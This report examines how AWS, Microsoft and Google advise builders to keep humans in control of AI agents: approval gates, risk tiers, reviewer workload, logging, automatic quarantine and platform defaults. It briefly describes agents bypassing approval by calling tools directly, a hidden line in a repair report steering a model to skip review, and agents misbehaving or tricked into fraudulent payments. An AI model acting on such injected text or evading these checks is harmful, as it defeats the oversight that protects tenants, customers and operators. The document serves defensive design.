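# Cloud providers' architecture guidance and the human oversight of AI agents

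## What architecture guidance is and how it reaches the builders of AI agents

Architecture guidance is the advice that cloud providers publish on how to design systems for their platforms. A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing and AI services; the three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Their guidance includes long frameworks of design questions, reference architectures (worked designs that a team can copy), catalogues of design patterns and posts on official blogs. For years it dealt mostly with things like backups, encryption and cost. Since 2025 it has also covered AI agents, including when a person must approve an action before an agent takes it.

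The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but those requirements do not apply before December 2027. Until then, the cloud providers' advice may be the most detailed text on human oversight that many development teams see. It is much less certain whether those teams follow it, or whether anyone faults them if they don't.

### Agents, oversight and approval gates

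An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that can change things outside it. *The Model Isn't the Boss* (Binko, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Azure architecture blog, gives the example of a housing organisation that maintains several thousand rented homes. Tenants report repairs by website, app or phone, often with a photo. A chatbot could look at the photo and describe the fault, such as a leaking pipe under a sink. An agent could then book a contractor, issue a payment instruction or alert a caseworker. Somebody can read a wrong description and disagree with it, whereas a wrong booking sends a plumber to the wrong flat.

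An AI agent is usually built around a large language model. The builder (the team that designs and configures the agent) adds access to information, tools and a memory. AWS advises builders to give the agent more freedom to act only when the task is complex enough to require it.

Human oversight means a person's ability to understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. One common way to provide it is an approval gate, where the agent pauses until a person allows or refuses its next action. In the repair case, the model would propose a booking, and software outside the model would hold the request while a housing officer reviewed it. If the officer agrees, the software makes the booking. Otherwise, it returns the refusal to the agent, which has to plan again. The software that holds the request must be outside the model, because a model that can call the booking system directly can skip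 the pause. Binko bases the whole design on that separation. The model reasons and recommends, while separate services check the organisation's policy and carry out the action. The model cannot decide for itself who asked for the work, which policy applies or who confirmed it.

Requiring approval for every step would make an agent slower than the process it replaced. Designers therefore often use tiered oversight, in which low-risk actions run freely, riskier ones trigger a notice and the riskiest need approval.

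Under the AI Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. If the housing organisation builds the agent for itself and runs it under its own name, it is both the AI Act provider and the deployer. If it buys the agent ready-made, the software firm is the AI Act provider and the housing organisation is only the deployer. The cloud provider whose platform they rent is usually neither for that agent, though it may be the AI Act provider of the underlying model.

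### How a well-architected framework works

The most structured form of architecture guidance is the well-architected framework. AWS launched its first such framework in 2015 and added a software tool for applying it in 2018, according to *AWS seeks to automate cloud optimization with new AI agent* (Ghoshal, 2026). Microsoft and Google publish similar frameworks.

AWS divides its framework into six pillars: operational excellence, security, reliability, performance efficiency, cost optimisation and sustainability. Each pillar contains questions, and each question has a set of best practices for answering it well. AWS rates the risk of leaving out each practice as high, medium or low. It also writes supplements, called lenses, for particular kinds of system. The Agentic AI Lens covers agents, and its reference list, *Appendix A*, contains 150 best practices under 41 questions. One reliability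 question is how a team gets agents to carry out tasks with predictable outcomes. Of the five practices listed under it, AWS rates two as medium risk, designing agents for small tasks and writing clear instructions, and the other three, including tiered human oversight, as high.

AWS's *Conclusion* to the lens advises teams to begin with the high-risk practices, but 90 of the 150 practices have that rating. The ratings reflect risk to the system under the pillar each practice belongs to, rather than danger to people specifically. AWS gives a high rating to shortening the wait before an agent's first words appear on the screen, because a slow answer counts as a serious failure of performance, and a medium rating to having several reviewers for critical operations.

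AWS presents these practices as the collective experience of teams that have run agents in production. Its *Contributors* page lists thirty people, all AWS employees and most of them solutions architects, the engineers who advise customers on design. They presumably drew on customers' experience, but the page credits no customer, regulator or outside researcher.

Customers apply a framework of this sort through a review. The customer picks one system, brings together the people who know it and goes through the questions, recording which practices are in place. The AWS tool then proposes an improvement plan. The review is voluntary and leads to no certificate. It can also take a lot of staff time. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a review typically took 10 to 15 specialists three to four hours, or 30 to 60 hours of expert time for a single system, according to ZenML's *Automating AWS Well-Architected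 Reviews at Scale with GenAI* (2025).

When AWS launched its responsible AI lens, it invited customers to ask their solutions architect or account representative for help applying it. Consultancies in AWS's partner network also offer help. A post on AWS's partner blog about PwC's work describes teams that cannot agree whether to pause a misbehaving agent, restrict it or keep watching it, and draws on AWS guidance for remedies such as time limits that stop a runaway process.

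AI is taking over much of this work. The software company Smarsh wanted to review its first agent against the Agentic AI Lens, which customers could not yet select in the AWS console. AWS reports that Smarsh's team turned the lens into instructions for the AI model Claude, which then checked all 150 practices against the agent's code repository and produced a workbook of evidence in hours instead of days. Claude Marketplaces' *Azure Well-Architected Review* is a similar set of instructions for Microsoft's five-pillar framework. It has a coding assistant inspect a system and file each risk it finds as a task for the developers. Automated reviews could bring the guidance to many teams that would never have assembled a dozen specialists. But they are limited in assessing human oversight, because a code repository can show that an approval gate exists but provides little evidence of whether the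 approver reads the requests.

### The guidance on agents since 2025

Nearly all the guidance that deals with agents dates from the past two years. AWS first published its Generative AI Lens on 15 April 2025, according to AWS's *Document revisions* (2025). In a separate guide to agents from July 2025, AWS said one benefit of agents is that they lower costs by automating decisions that previously needed human input or oversight. AWS's later lens calls human oversight essential. The two statements are compatible, since a company can automate some decisions and keep people on others, but the emphasis shifted towards oversight.

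On 18 November 2025, AWS (2025) announced a Responsible AI Lens and updates to its machine learning and generative AI lenses. InfoQ's *AWS Expands Well-Architected Framework with Responsible AI* lists the ten qualities of an AI system that the new lens covers, including controllability. The updated Generative AI Lens, which AWS dates to 19 November, has a new section on agents.

Microsoft's agent adoption guidance followed in December 2025. It is part of the company's Cloud Adoption Framework, which covers decisions for a whole organisation. For the design of a single system, Microsoft refers readers to its Azure Architecture Center and its well-architected framework. Google Cloud's *Agentic AI architecture guides*, a collection of eight that includes one on choosing a design pattern, lists 25 November 2025 as the date of its last review but no date of first publication. Google may therefore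 have published before Microsoft, and possibly before AWS's November update.

AWS then extended its lens for banks and other financial firms to cover agents, on 27 January 2026 according to AWS News' *Announcing the Well-Architected FSI Lens updated for Generative AI and Agentic AI* (2026). AWS added that version directly to the catalogue of its review tool, so a bank could select it there while Smarsh still had to improvise with the more detailed Agentic AI Lens. The Agentic AI Lens has no clear publication date, but 2026 is the most likely year. It must have come after AWS's November 2025 announcement, which listed three AI lenses and none for agents.

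The guidance has a large potential audience. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group figures for worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, when AWS had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Together they had 61% of a market that had grown by 55% in a year to $168 billion a quarter. Their joint share has barely changed since the third quarter of 2023, when it was 61%; it was 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Over the latest year, AWS lost three points and Google gained three. These shares cover spending on all kinds of computing, so they show how many organisations the guidance could reach, but not how many agents run on each platform or how many builders have opened the documents.

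### Three channels into practice

Advice becomes practice through documents, through platform defaults and through paid products that carry out the advice.

Documents are the weakest of these because they depend on the builder finding the right page, reading it and doing the extra work. A builder in a hurry can skip all 150 practices and still have a working agent the same day.

A platform default is what a product does when the builder changes no settings, so it affects even builders who have read none of the guidance. Suppose the housing organisation connects its booking system to an agent platform and leaves every setting alone. If the platform pauses for approval before each booking, the organisation has an approval gate that nobody there chose. If the platform runs its tools without pausing, there is no gate, even if the same company's documents recommend one. A cloud provider's defaults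 can therefore conflict with its guidance, and an inattentive builder will end up with the defaults.

Some products do work that guidance documents leave to the reader. Some of these come from the cloud providers' partners. Mastek's *Agentic WAFR*, listed on AWS's marketplace, offers an automated review for about $2 to $12 in place of two to four weeks of consultants' time. The seller promises results in three minutes at the top of the listing and in five to seven minutes further down. Cloud providers are entering the same business. In October 2026 AWS released a preview of its Well-Architected Agent, which, as Ghoshal explains, examines the customer's systems directly instead of relying on answers to a questionnaire. The older, questionnaire-based tool goes no further than an improvement plan, but the new one can supply the commands and configuration file changes needed to carry out a recommendation.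 A team that accepts those changes may adopt a practice without having read the guidance on it.

The channels also reinforce one another. When AWS announced its lenses in November 2025, it said its own services, including its AI platform Bedrock, powered the improvements. A reader who follows the document may well end up renting those services, which come with their own defaults.

### When a recommendation becomes a norm

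None of this makes the guidance a norm. A recommendation becomes a norm only when people follow it, expect others in their position to follow it, and find fault with those who don't. Each of these conditions can hold without the others.

A default can make a behaviour widespread without making it a norm. Thousands of agents might pause before making a payment because the platform came set up that way, even if no builder has formed a view about it. If the cloud provider switched the setting off in the next release, the pauses would stop and few builders would object. If there were a norm, they would turn the setting back on or explain to somebody why they hadn't. A norm can also exist when most firms don't follow it. Professionals may agree that a person should approve every large payment, and criticise any firm that lets an agent pay unsupervised, while most firms quietly allow it.

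Each condition needs its own kind of evidence. Figures on how builders configure their agents could help show whether they follow the advice, provided the figures separate deliberate choices from untouched settings. Smarsh's review is a deliberate choice, but it is only one company's, and AWS reported it on its own blog. Evidence of expectations would appear in buyers' questions to suppliers, or in contracts that treat a practice as standard. Fault-finding is the hardest to establish. A well-architected review produces a list of shortcomings, but the customer requests that list and can ignore it with no consequence beyond the risk itself. Stronger evidence would be an auditor qualifying a report, an insurer refusing a claim or a court finding negligence because an agent had no approval gate where the guidance called for one.

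## What Amazon, Microsoft and Google tell builders about human oversight

Amazon, Microsoft and Google give different kinds of guidance on approval gates. AWS goes into the most detail, down to what a reviewer should see on the screen, but two of its main instructions conflict. Microsoft's governance advice focuses on knowing which agents exist, who owns them and what they can access. Google presents human approval as one of twelve design patterns, to be used for tasks that need it.

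### The oversight practices in AWS's lens

Seven of the 150 best practices in AWS's Agentic AI Lens are mainly about people reviewing or approving something. This narrow count is based on each practice's title and the question it answers. It includes practices where a person reviews an agent's action or a change to the agent, and practices meant to help that person decide well.

| Practice | What AWS recommends | Risk if neglected |
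|---|---|---|
| OPS01-BP02 | Handovers between agents, with a route to a person | High |
| OPS06-BP03 | Expert validation and business approval of changes to an agent | High |
| SEC04-BP02 | Human approval of critical decisions | High |
| SEC07-BP01 | Management of reviewers' cognitive load | Medium |
| SEC07-BP02 | Confidence indicators and manipulation warnings for reviewers | Medium |
| SEC07-BP03 | Several reviewers for critical operations | Medium |
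| REL02-BP05 | Tiered oversight and approval workflows | High |

The codes give the pillar, the question and the practice, so REL02-BP05 is the fifth best practice under the second reliability question. AWS puts the word AGENT in front of each code.

The count could reasonably be broader. It would rise to eight with AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements*, which teams use to decide who must sign off a change to an agent. Human oversight also includes monitoring an agent and being able to stop it, and perhaps a dozen more practices help with that, covering subjects such as logs, tracing, anomaly detection and emergency procedures. Including them would bring the total to about 20, still fewer than the 24 practices on cost.

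Oversight is more prominent in AWS's general statements. It is one of the five principles in AWS's *Design principles*, which calls for deeper human review of more consequential actions, and one of the five key themes in the lens's conclusion.

### Sorting actions by risk and reversibility

The plainest version of tiered oversight is in AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, the reliability practice. The builder sorts the agent's actions into three tiers, according to their impact and whether anyone can undo them:

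- Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, and the agent simply takes them.
- Notify actions are medium-risk. The agent takes them too, but an operator knows about it.
- Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person's explicit permission.

Read literally, the "or" in the approve tier means that even a harmless action needs approval if it is irreversible. For example, the housing organisation's repair agent might text a tenant to confirm an appointment. The text can't be unsent, so a housing officer would have to approve every one. Most builders will presumably read "irreversible" as "irreversible and serious", though AWS doesn't say that.

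The notify tier is a form of monitoring, since the notice doesn't delay the action. An operator who reads it an hour later can try to reverse the action but can no longer prevent it.

AWS recommends enforcing the tiers with software outside the model. The builder writes the tiers as policies, and a gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request against them before it reaches a tool. An automated filter rejects requests that clearly break the rules, leaving ambiguous ones for human review.

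A request that reaches a reviewer should describe the action, the agent's reasoning, the assessed impact and the agent's previous actions. AWS also recommends a time limit on each request, so that an absent reviewer doesn't stall the agent forever. When the time runs out, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The builder should log each decision with the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time, and monitor the queue's length to see whether reviews are piling up.

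### Approval rules in the security pillar

AWS's security practice, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, covers much of the same ground, but AWS wrote it with an attacker in mind. It is the more demanding of the two texts and the more useful for a builder who has to make approval work.

AWS's most distinctive rule is that a system can't rely on a language model to decide whether an action is risky if the model has read the same untrusted material as the request. Deterministic logic, meaning rules that always return the same answer for the same input, must make the final decision. A model may also assess the risk, but the rules have to check its assessment. Suppose a tenant's repair report contains a hidden line saying that the job is routine and needs no approval. A model that reads the report might classify the job as safe because of that line. A fixed rule that sends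 all payments to a reviewer would still apply, because it doesn't depend on what the report says.

The rules can use fixed facts about the operation, such as the type of action and what it affects, as well as circumstances such as how often such requests arrive, the time of day, where the request came from and any recent anomalies. A booking rated low-risk on a weekday morning might be rated higher-risk at 3 a.m. if it is the fortieth in ten minutes.

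As a baseline, AWS proposes three levels:

- Operations that only read data proceed on their own.
- Low-risk writes, which change data without much danger, need one reviewer.
- Higher-risk operations need stricter approval. AWS's examples are financial transactions, data deletion and external communications.

In AWS's guidance, "stricter" can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel, but it can also mean a single reviewer if the builder's risk policy permits it. A builder could therefore stay within the baseline while requiring only one reviewer for deleting a database, the same as for a trivial edit.

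AWS expects the reviewer to see the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the possible consequences. This can be a lot of text, so the builder should store the full record before sending the request, make it available in the same interface where the reviewer approves or refuses, and highlight the most important factors. AWS warns that showing only the proposed action turns review into a formality.

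If nobody answers in time, the request can go to a second reviewer or to management, or the system can fall back on a safe default, which AWS says is typically to block the operation. Blocking works for a payment, which can usually wait until morning, but it works less well for the repair agent when a pipe bursts at night and the only housing officer on the rota is asleep. The builder has to decide what a safe fallback is for each action, and AWS offers no method for doing so.

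The design partly determines who the reviewer is. In one AWS design, a workflow pauses and sends the request to a separate reviewer, who answers through an approval application. In another, the agent asks the person using it to say yes or no. AWS recommends the second design for interactive uses where the user is also the approver. These users know what they wanted, so they may spot a misunderstanding quickly, but they are also the people most eager for the agent to finish.

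A reviewer may approve an operation once and let later operations of the same pattern go through without asking again, which AWS calls a persistent trust grant. This moves human judgment to the moment of the grant. AWS says each grant should cover a specific command, resource or form of request. The riskiest operations should either be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals, and someone must be able to audit and revoke every grant. AWS also says builders shouldn't issue grants that cover a whole type of operation without further limits, because such grants remove human oversight from every operation of that type.

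AWS asks builders to keep a slightly fuller log for this practice than for the reliability practice. It should record the operation, the decision, the reviewer's identity, any escalation, and the times of both the notification and the response. From the two times, a manager could notice that somebody approved a long and complicated request two seconds after opening it. AWS tells builders to check these figures periodically for signs of reviewer fatigue and to adjust the tiers accordingly.

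### Where the two practices conflict

An online shop might run an agent that can change the delivery address on an order still in the warehouse. The change is low-risk, and staff can reverse it until the van leaves. Under the reliability practice, this is an autonomous action, so the agent changes the address without notifying anyone. The agent has to wait for a reviewer under the security practice, which treats the change as a low-risk write. A builder can't follow both practices, and AWS rates the risk of neglecting either one as high.

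If the agent makes 1,000 of these changes a day and each review takes 30 seconds, the security practice requires more than eight hours of reviewer time a day, while the reliability practice requires none. The reviewer would spend those hours approving near-identical trivial requests, which AWS itself thinks is how rubber-stamping starts.

The reliability practice sorts actions by their consequences, while the security baseline starts from whether the agent reads or writes, which can make the baseline less strict. For example, an agent that opens a confidential medical file is only reading, so the baseline lets it proceed. A builder following the reliability practice might put the same action in the approve tier because nobody can undo a disclosure.

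A builder could reconcile them in several ways. AWS presents the security levels as a baseline, so the builder could adjust them. The builder could also use a standing approval, in which a reviewer agrees once that the agent may change addresses on orders still in the warehouse. This would work much like the autonomous tier, except that a named person would have granted the permission and someone could withdraw it. Or the builder could decide that address changes aren't low-risk, since a thief might use one to redirect a parcel, and move them to the approve tier. Each of these is sensible, but AWS doesn't tell builders to use any of them to resolve the conflict.

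The lens's conclusion follows the reliability version. In it, AWS describes low-risk actions that proceed autonomously, medium-risk actions that trigger notifications and high-risk actions that need explicit approval. It doesn't mention a reviewer for low-risk writes, so a team that read only the conclusion would miss the stricter rule.

This makes the lens a weaker standard for holding builders to account. If an auditor found the shop's agent changing addresses without review, the auditor could cite the security practice, but the builder could cite the reliability practice in response.

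### AWS's other ways of sorting risk

Builders who read further in AWS's guidance will meet more schemes. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* (SME stands for subject-matter expert) has three tiers for changes to the agent itself, as opposed to the actions it takes:

- Low-risk changes, such as minor rewording of the agent's instructions, need only automated tests.
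- Medium-risk changes, such as connecting a new tool, also need review by a colleague.
- High-risk changes include a new model, altered safety filters and any increase in the agent's autonomy. They need approval from several people, among them the technical lead and the business owner.

This complements the action tiers. Moving payments from "approve" to "autonomous" would increase the agent's autonomy, so a developer would need those signatures to do it.

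For timeouts, AWS suggests that when an approver is unavailable, the system might approve low-risk changes automatically and pass riskier ones to a backup approver. This is odd because low-risk changes in this scheme don't need a human approver. Either the rule for low-risk changes never applies, or AWS is using "low-risk" more loosely here than it did a few paragraphs earlier. In the second case, a change that was supposed to be reviewed by a colleague might go live without review because the colleague was away.

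AWS also sorts whole systems into four scopes with its Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix, which the security practice refers builders to as a model they can adapt. Huang summarises the scopes in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. Scope 1 systems only read, in a fixed sequence that a person starts. In scope 2, a person approves every action. Scope 3 agents act on their own once a person starts them, and human guidance is optional. Scope 4 agents start work themselves, and people oversee them only at a strategic level.

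The matrix is hard to reconcile with the tiers. Scope 2, as Huang describes it, has people approve all actions, but the security practice lists sending every action to human review, whatever the risk, as a mistake. AWS's example of scope 4 is an agent that reads meeting notes, sees that the attendees agreed to meet again, checks their calendars and sends the invitation. If an attendee works for another company, the invitation is an external communication, and under the security practice, somebody should approve it first.

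The lens's design principles add four levels of autonomy: observer, assistant, autonomous and orchestrator. AWS tells builders to define these levels in advance, but the principles don't match them to the action tiers or the scopes.

Other triggers depend on how the work is going, whatever the type of action. In AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, an agent hands a task to a person when its confidence falls below a set level, when the stakes are high or when it has used up its permitted retries. AWS distinguishes these escalations from handoffs between agents, which happen when a task needs an ability the current agent lacks. In AWS's view, confusing the two either floods people with routine work or sends serious decisions through automatic routing. AWS also warns that two agents can end up waiting for each other without anyone noticing,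 because every operation looks healthy. The builder therefore needs an alarm that reassigns the task, alerts a person or does both.

AWS's *Operational practices for agentic AI systems* describes five levels of organisational maturity and introduces human escalation paths at level 2, for the most common scenarios. The descriptions of the higher levels are mostly about shared standards, automated correction and, at level 5, self-improvement, and add nothing on human reviewers. AWS uses firmer language for banks and other financial firms. According to AWS News, the updated finance lens includes mandatory review workflows for critical AI processes and thresholds for human oversight of agents, although the well-architected review that would check for them remains voluntary.

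### Protecting the reviewers

One of the lens's security questions asks how a team protects human oversight from manipulation and detects rogue agents. It is unusual in treating the reviewer as a weak point, vulnerable to both attackers and heavy workloads. Three of its five practices concern reviewers directly: managing their cognitive load, giving them confidence indicators and warnings, and using several reviewers for critical operations. AWS rates all three as medium risk.

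AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* separates two kinds of review that people often treat as one. In the first, the agent recommends something and the reviewer judges whether the recommendation is correct. The agent's confidence is useful here, because a low score suggests a mistake. In the second, the agent proposes a dangerous action and the reviewer decides whether to allow it. The agent's confidence is of little use here, because the agent wouldn't have proposed the action if it had judged it wrong. The reviewer needs evidence from systems independent of the agent, such as anomaly detection, policy checks and warnings that the original request looks like an attack.

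That distinction matters for the escalation rule above because an agent that hands over to a person only when its confidence is low will not do so when it is confidently wrong. Nor will it hand over when an attacker has convinced it that a fraudulent payment is legitimate. The other triggers, especially high stakes, have to cover those cases.

AWS also wants scores to come with plain explanations, for instance a note that the source material doesn't support the agent's answer well and that the reviewer should check it independently. A number alone could lead reviewers to trust high scores too much. Reviewers should also see any downward trend in the agent's test results, and similar past decisions so that an unusual request stands out. For other measures to display, AWS suggests choosing things the reviewer couldn't easily verify in the time available.

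All this is good advice, which makes AWS's risk ratings hard to understand. AWS rates neglecting to set up human approval as high risk, but neglecting the practices that keep approvers alert and informed as medium. A team that follows AWS's advice to start with the high-risk practices will build the approval gate first and address the reviewer's workload later, if at all. Amazon's own security staff evidently know the danger. In an article about the company's doubts over human review, The Next Web quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, as saying that human-in-the-loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard".

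### How AWS would stop an agent

The same security question includes one practice that AWS rates as high risk, and it relies much less on people. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* calls for noticing when an agent starts behaving strangely and cutting it off within minutes. The builder first records what is normal for that agent. For a customer support agent, that might be how many emails it sends and how often it looks up different customers' records. For a coding agent, it might be the commands it runs.

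When the agent strays far enough from its usual pattern, software acts without waiting for anybody. It takes these steps in order:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, so that investigators have evidence.
2. It withdraws the agent's credentials by attaching a rule that denies everything.
3. It alerts the other systems that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a fallback.

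Withdrawing the credentials is essential because if the team merely shuts down the program, somebody can restart it with all its old permissions. The drawback of taking the snapshot first is that the agent keeps its access until the snapshot is finished.

AWS considers it a mistake to rely on manual quarantine, because an agent could carry on for hours before anyone responded. An automated system can therefore quarantine an agent without human approval. People keep a manual override to quarantine or restore an agent, and AWS recommends requiring more than one person to authorise restoring it. AWS also wants teams to test the whole procedure every quarter.

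### Microsoft's emphasis on control of the whole fleet

Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* is more for the people who run an organisation's technology than for the team building one agent. Microsoft wants leaders to know what agents they have and who is responsible for each one, and to be able to restrict an agent's access, watch its activity and stop it when it misbehaves. Microsoft mainly recommends a single control plane, one central place for managing every agent, whichever platform it runs on.

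The control plane depends on fairly basic administration. Every agent goes into one registry, with its owner, purpose, platform and access, and gets its own identity. If three agents share a login, the records don't show which one paid an invoice, and disabling the login stops all three. Microsoft wants the same policies to apply to every agent, including those from other companies, and wants responsibility to rest with the leaders who already handle cloud governance, security and compliance.

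It also calls for tight limits on what an agent can reach. An agent that fetches data for a user should have only that user's permissions, so that an internal helpdesk agent shows employees only their own personnel records. Such limits reduce the need for approval, because nobody has to review an action the agent cannot take.

Microsoft recommends "monitoring rather than immediate restrictions" for controls on the environments where agents run, reasoning that rigid policies slow development. Teams first audit what agents do, then look for patterns and gradually tighten the rules. AWS's reliability practice instead has the builder sort actions into tiers and enforce them before the agent can execute anything. Under an audit-first policy, staff might learn about a wrong payment from the records, after the money had gone. Microsoft does require some measures from the start, including baseline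 security for all agents and adversarial testing before each agent's release.

In its responsible AI rules, Microsoft tells organisations to make someone accountable for approving deployments and then monitoring compliance with ethical standards. People also decide which tools agents may use and which outside systems they may contact. The article has no rule for approving individual actions. If the housing organisation followed only this article, an accountable person would approve the repair agent once, and the agent would then book plumbers while being monitored.

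The article does not cover the design of individual systems, which Microsoft addresses in other guidance. Some of that guidance is more specific about approval, such as Binko's design for the repair agent.

Microsoft says organisations should plan in advance how to disable an agent quickly if it malfunctions or causes harm, how to preserve the logs, and how to inform those affected inside the organisation. They should also run drills if the agent supports critical operations. Unlike AWS's guidance, Microsoft's article gives no sequence of steps for stopping an agent. AWS also asks for a full record of the agent's reasoning and data for each approval, whereas Microsoft warns against storing sensitive content unnecessarily and tells organisations to keep only what compliance or operations require. A hospital that followed both would have to decide how much of a patient's file to include in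 the record of an approval.

### Google's human-in-the-loop pattern

Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* treats human involvement as a design choice. Builders first describe their task, including its complexity, speed requirements and budget, and whether it involves high-stakes decisions, safety-critical operations or subjective approvals. They then choose among twelve patterns, including a human-in-the-loop pattern. Most of the twelve are ways of arranging agents, for example in a sequence, in parallel or under a coordinator.

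In that pattern, the agent pauses at a checkpoint set by the builder and calls an external system to wait for a person, who can approve a decision, correct an error or supply missing information. Google Cloud describes an agent that removes health information from patient records so that researchers can use them. The agent redacts the records by itself, then waits for a compliance officer to check them and approve their release. The checkpoint is well placed because the officer can inspect the finished work before the data is released, and nobody can take the data back afterwards.

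The one drawback Google mentions is that the builder has to create and maintain the external system people use to review the work. A human checkpoint can be added to almost any of the other patterns, but Google lists this one under workflows with special requirements, so a builder could easily conclude that human approval is only for unusual projects.

Another of the twelve patterns, custom logic, shows that Google and AWS would treat refunds differently. In Google's example, two smaller agents check who bought the item and whether it qualifies for a refund. If it does, another agent issues the refund without human involvement. Under AWS's security practice, a refund needs approval because it is a financial transaction. Google suggests human approval for a large financial transaction, which would presumably let ordinary refunds through, but it doesn't define "large".

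Google's catalogue also includes a review and critique pattern, in which another AI agent can approve a piece of work, reject it or send it back. This may well improve quality, and it costs less than a person's time. However, it is not human oversight, even though Google also uses the word "approve" for decisions made by people.

Google goes further in a reference architecture for an agent that connects a company's separate business systems. It recommends a human-in-the-loop flow for business-critical systems, so that supervisors can "approve, override, or pause agent actions". A supervisor who can pause the agent may step in when something looks wrong halfway through, rather than waiting for it to reach an approval checkpoint. However, Google makes this recommendation in a single sentence and doesn't name a component that would do the pausing, although it points to a specific feature each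 time in its neighbouring advice on agents' identities and network traffic.

In this architecture, work can reach the agent through a custom website or application, a chat interface, or another program that reports an event. Google Cloud mentions support for human-in-the-loop processes only for the custom application. When another program starts the agent, there is no user to ask, so the builder has to find a reviewer and a way to reach them.

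### The three compared

The table covers the AWS practices, Microsoft's governance article and the two Google documents discussed above. "Not stated" means those texts contain no instruction on the point.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers review** | High risk or irreversibility (reliability practice); any write (security practice); low confidence, high stakes or repeated failure | Deployment of an agent; for individual actions, not stated | A checkpoint set in advance, for high-stakes, sensitive or subjective work |
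| **Who reviews** | One or more reviewers, or the agent's user; for major changes to the agent, the technical lead and business owner among others | Someone accountable for approving deployments | A supervisor, or a specialist such as a compliance officer |
| **What happens on timeout** | Another reviewer or a manager gets the request, or the system falls back on a safe option, typically blocking the action | Not stated | Not stated |
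| **What the logs contain** | The action, decision, reason, reviewer's identity, times and any escalation | Agents' activity and access, with no unnecessary sensitive content | Structured logs and traces of the agent's work; for approvals, not stated |
| **How to stop an agent** | Automatic withdrawal of credentials after a snapshot, plus a manual override; several people to restore it | A plan, made in advance, to disable it quickly | Supervisors can pause it; method not stated |

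In Google's pattern, the agent waits for a person, with no time limit specified. AWS warns against this because an agent can stall indefinitely when the reviewer is away. Builders in a hurry may then be tempted to remove the review step.

None of these texts defines high risk precisely enough for two builders to reach the same answer. AWS comes closest by listing payments, deletions and external messages, but it gives no amounts, and Google's "large financial transaction" could mean £500 or £5 million. Builders classify the actions themselves, and a builder under pressure to show savings has a reason to call the agent's most common action low-risk. AWS requires the business owner to approve increases in autonomy, which provides some check on later changes, though the owner may want the savings too.

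The guidance also contains very little about the reviewer's position in the organisation. It describes approvals by supervisors, compliance officers and business owners, but doesn't specify what a reviewer must know about the agent or the subject, or whether the reviewer should be independent of the team that benefits when the agent works quickly. A junior housing officer who has the right to refuse a booking may hesitate to do so if every refusal counts against the department's repair times.

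The guidance says little about the people affected by an agent's decisions, such as a tenant whose repair it wrongly cancels or a customer whose refund it refuses. These people have no role in the approval process. AWS wants the reviewer to see an assessment of the impact, which may help the people affected indirectly. But none of these texts recommends telling them that an agent made the decision and a person approved it, or giving them a way to challenge it.

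## What the platforms do when the builder chooses nothing

When a builder changes no settings, some platforms pause before every tool call, and others run every call immediately. Several of the strictest controls take effect only after the builder creates and connects them.

### How strongly defaults hold

Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested the effect of defaults in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), an online experiment that asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. One randomly assigned group imagined a state where people are donors only if they sign up, and another imagined a state where people are donors unless they opt out. A third group had to choose with no default. Changing the answer took one click. In the first group 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% in the second and 79% in the third.

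Since the groups were random, the default almost certainly caused the 40-point gap. The third group's answers suggest that many people in the first had no objection to donating and just kept the default. But the choice was hypothetical, and a builder connecting an agent to a payment system has more reason to check a setting than someone filling in a survey.

Approval settings also differ from organ donation in that builders notice one default much sooner than the other. If a platform pauses before every call, the builder finds out within minutes, because the agent stops until somebody answers. If it never pauses, everything seems to work, and the builder may not discover the setting until something goes wrong. Builders are therefore likely to leave a default of "off" in place longer than a default of "on".

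### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock Agents is AWS's service for building an agent from a model and a set of functions the agent can call. It runs those functions without asking anyone unless the builder changes that. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* explains that developers can enable confirmation for particular actions, and AWS's technical reference for the setting, *Function*, lists it as an optional field. *Bedrock Agentsでユーザー確認機能が追加されたので試してみた* (2024), a developer's test from the month the feature appeared, found it disabled by default.

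With confirmation switched on, a call goes through these steps:

1. The agent decides to call a function, such as one that books a plumber.
2. Bedrock sends the function's name and the proposed values to the builder's application.
3. The application shows them to the user, who confirms or denies the action.
4. The application returns the answer, and the function runs only if the user confirmed it.

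Bedrock's other method, return of control, passes the whole call to the application, which can ask a user, check or change the values, or reject the call. It applies to every action in a group, whereas the builder sets confirmation for each action separately. Return of control may involve no person, since the application's own code can make the decision. A builder who turns on confirmation still has to write the screen that asks the user. For both methods, AWS leaves time limits and escalation to the application, so the builder also has to decide what happens if the user doesn't respond.

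### AgentCore Policy

AgentCore is a set of AWS services for running agents. Its gateway is a single entry point for an agent's tool calls, and the builder can attach a policy engine that checks each call against rules written in a language called Cedar. By default, the engine denies any action that no rule permits, and one rule forbidding an action overrides any number permitting it, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. A new rule takes effect immediately unless the builder marks it as log-only, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*.

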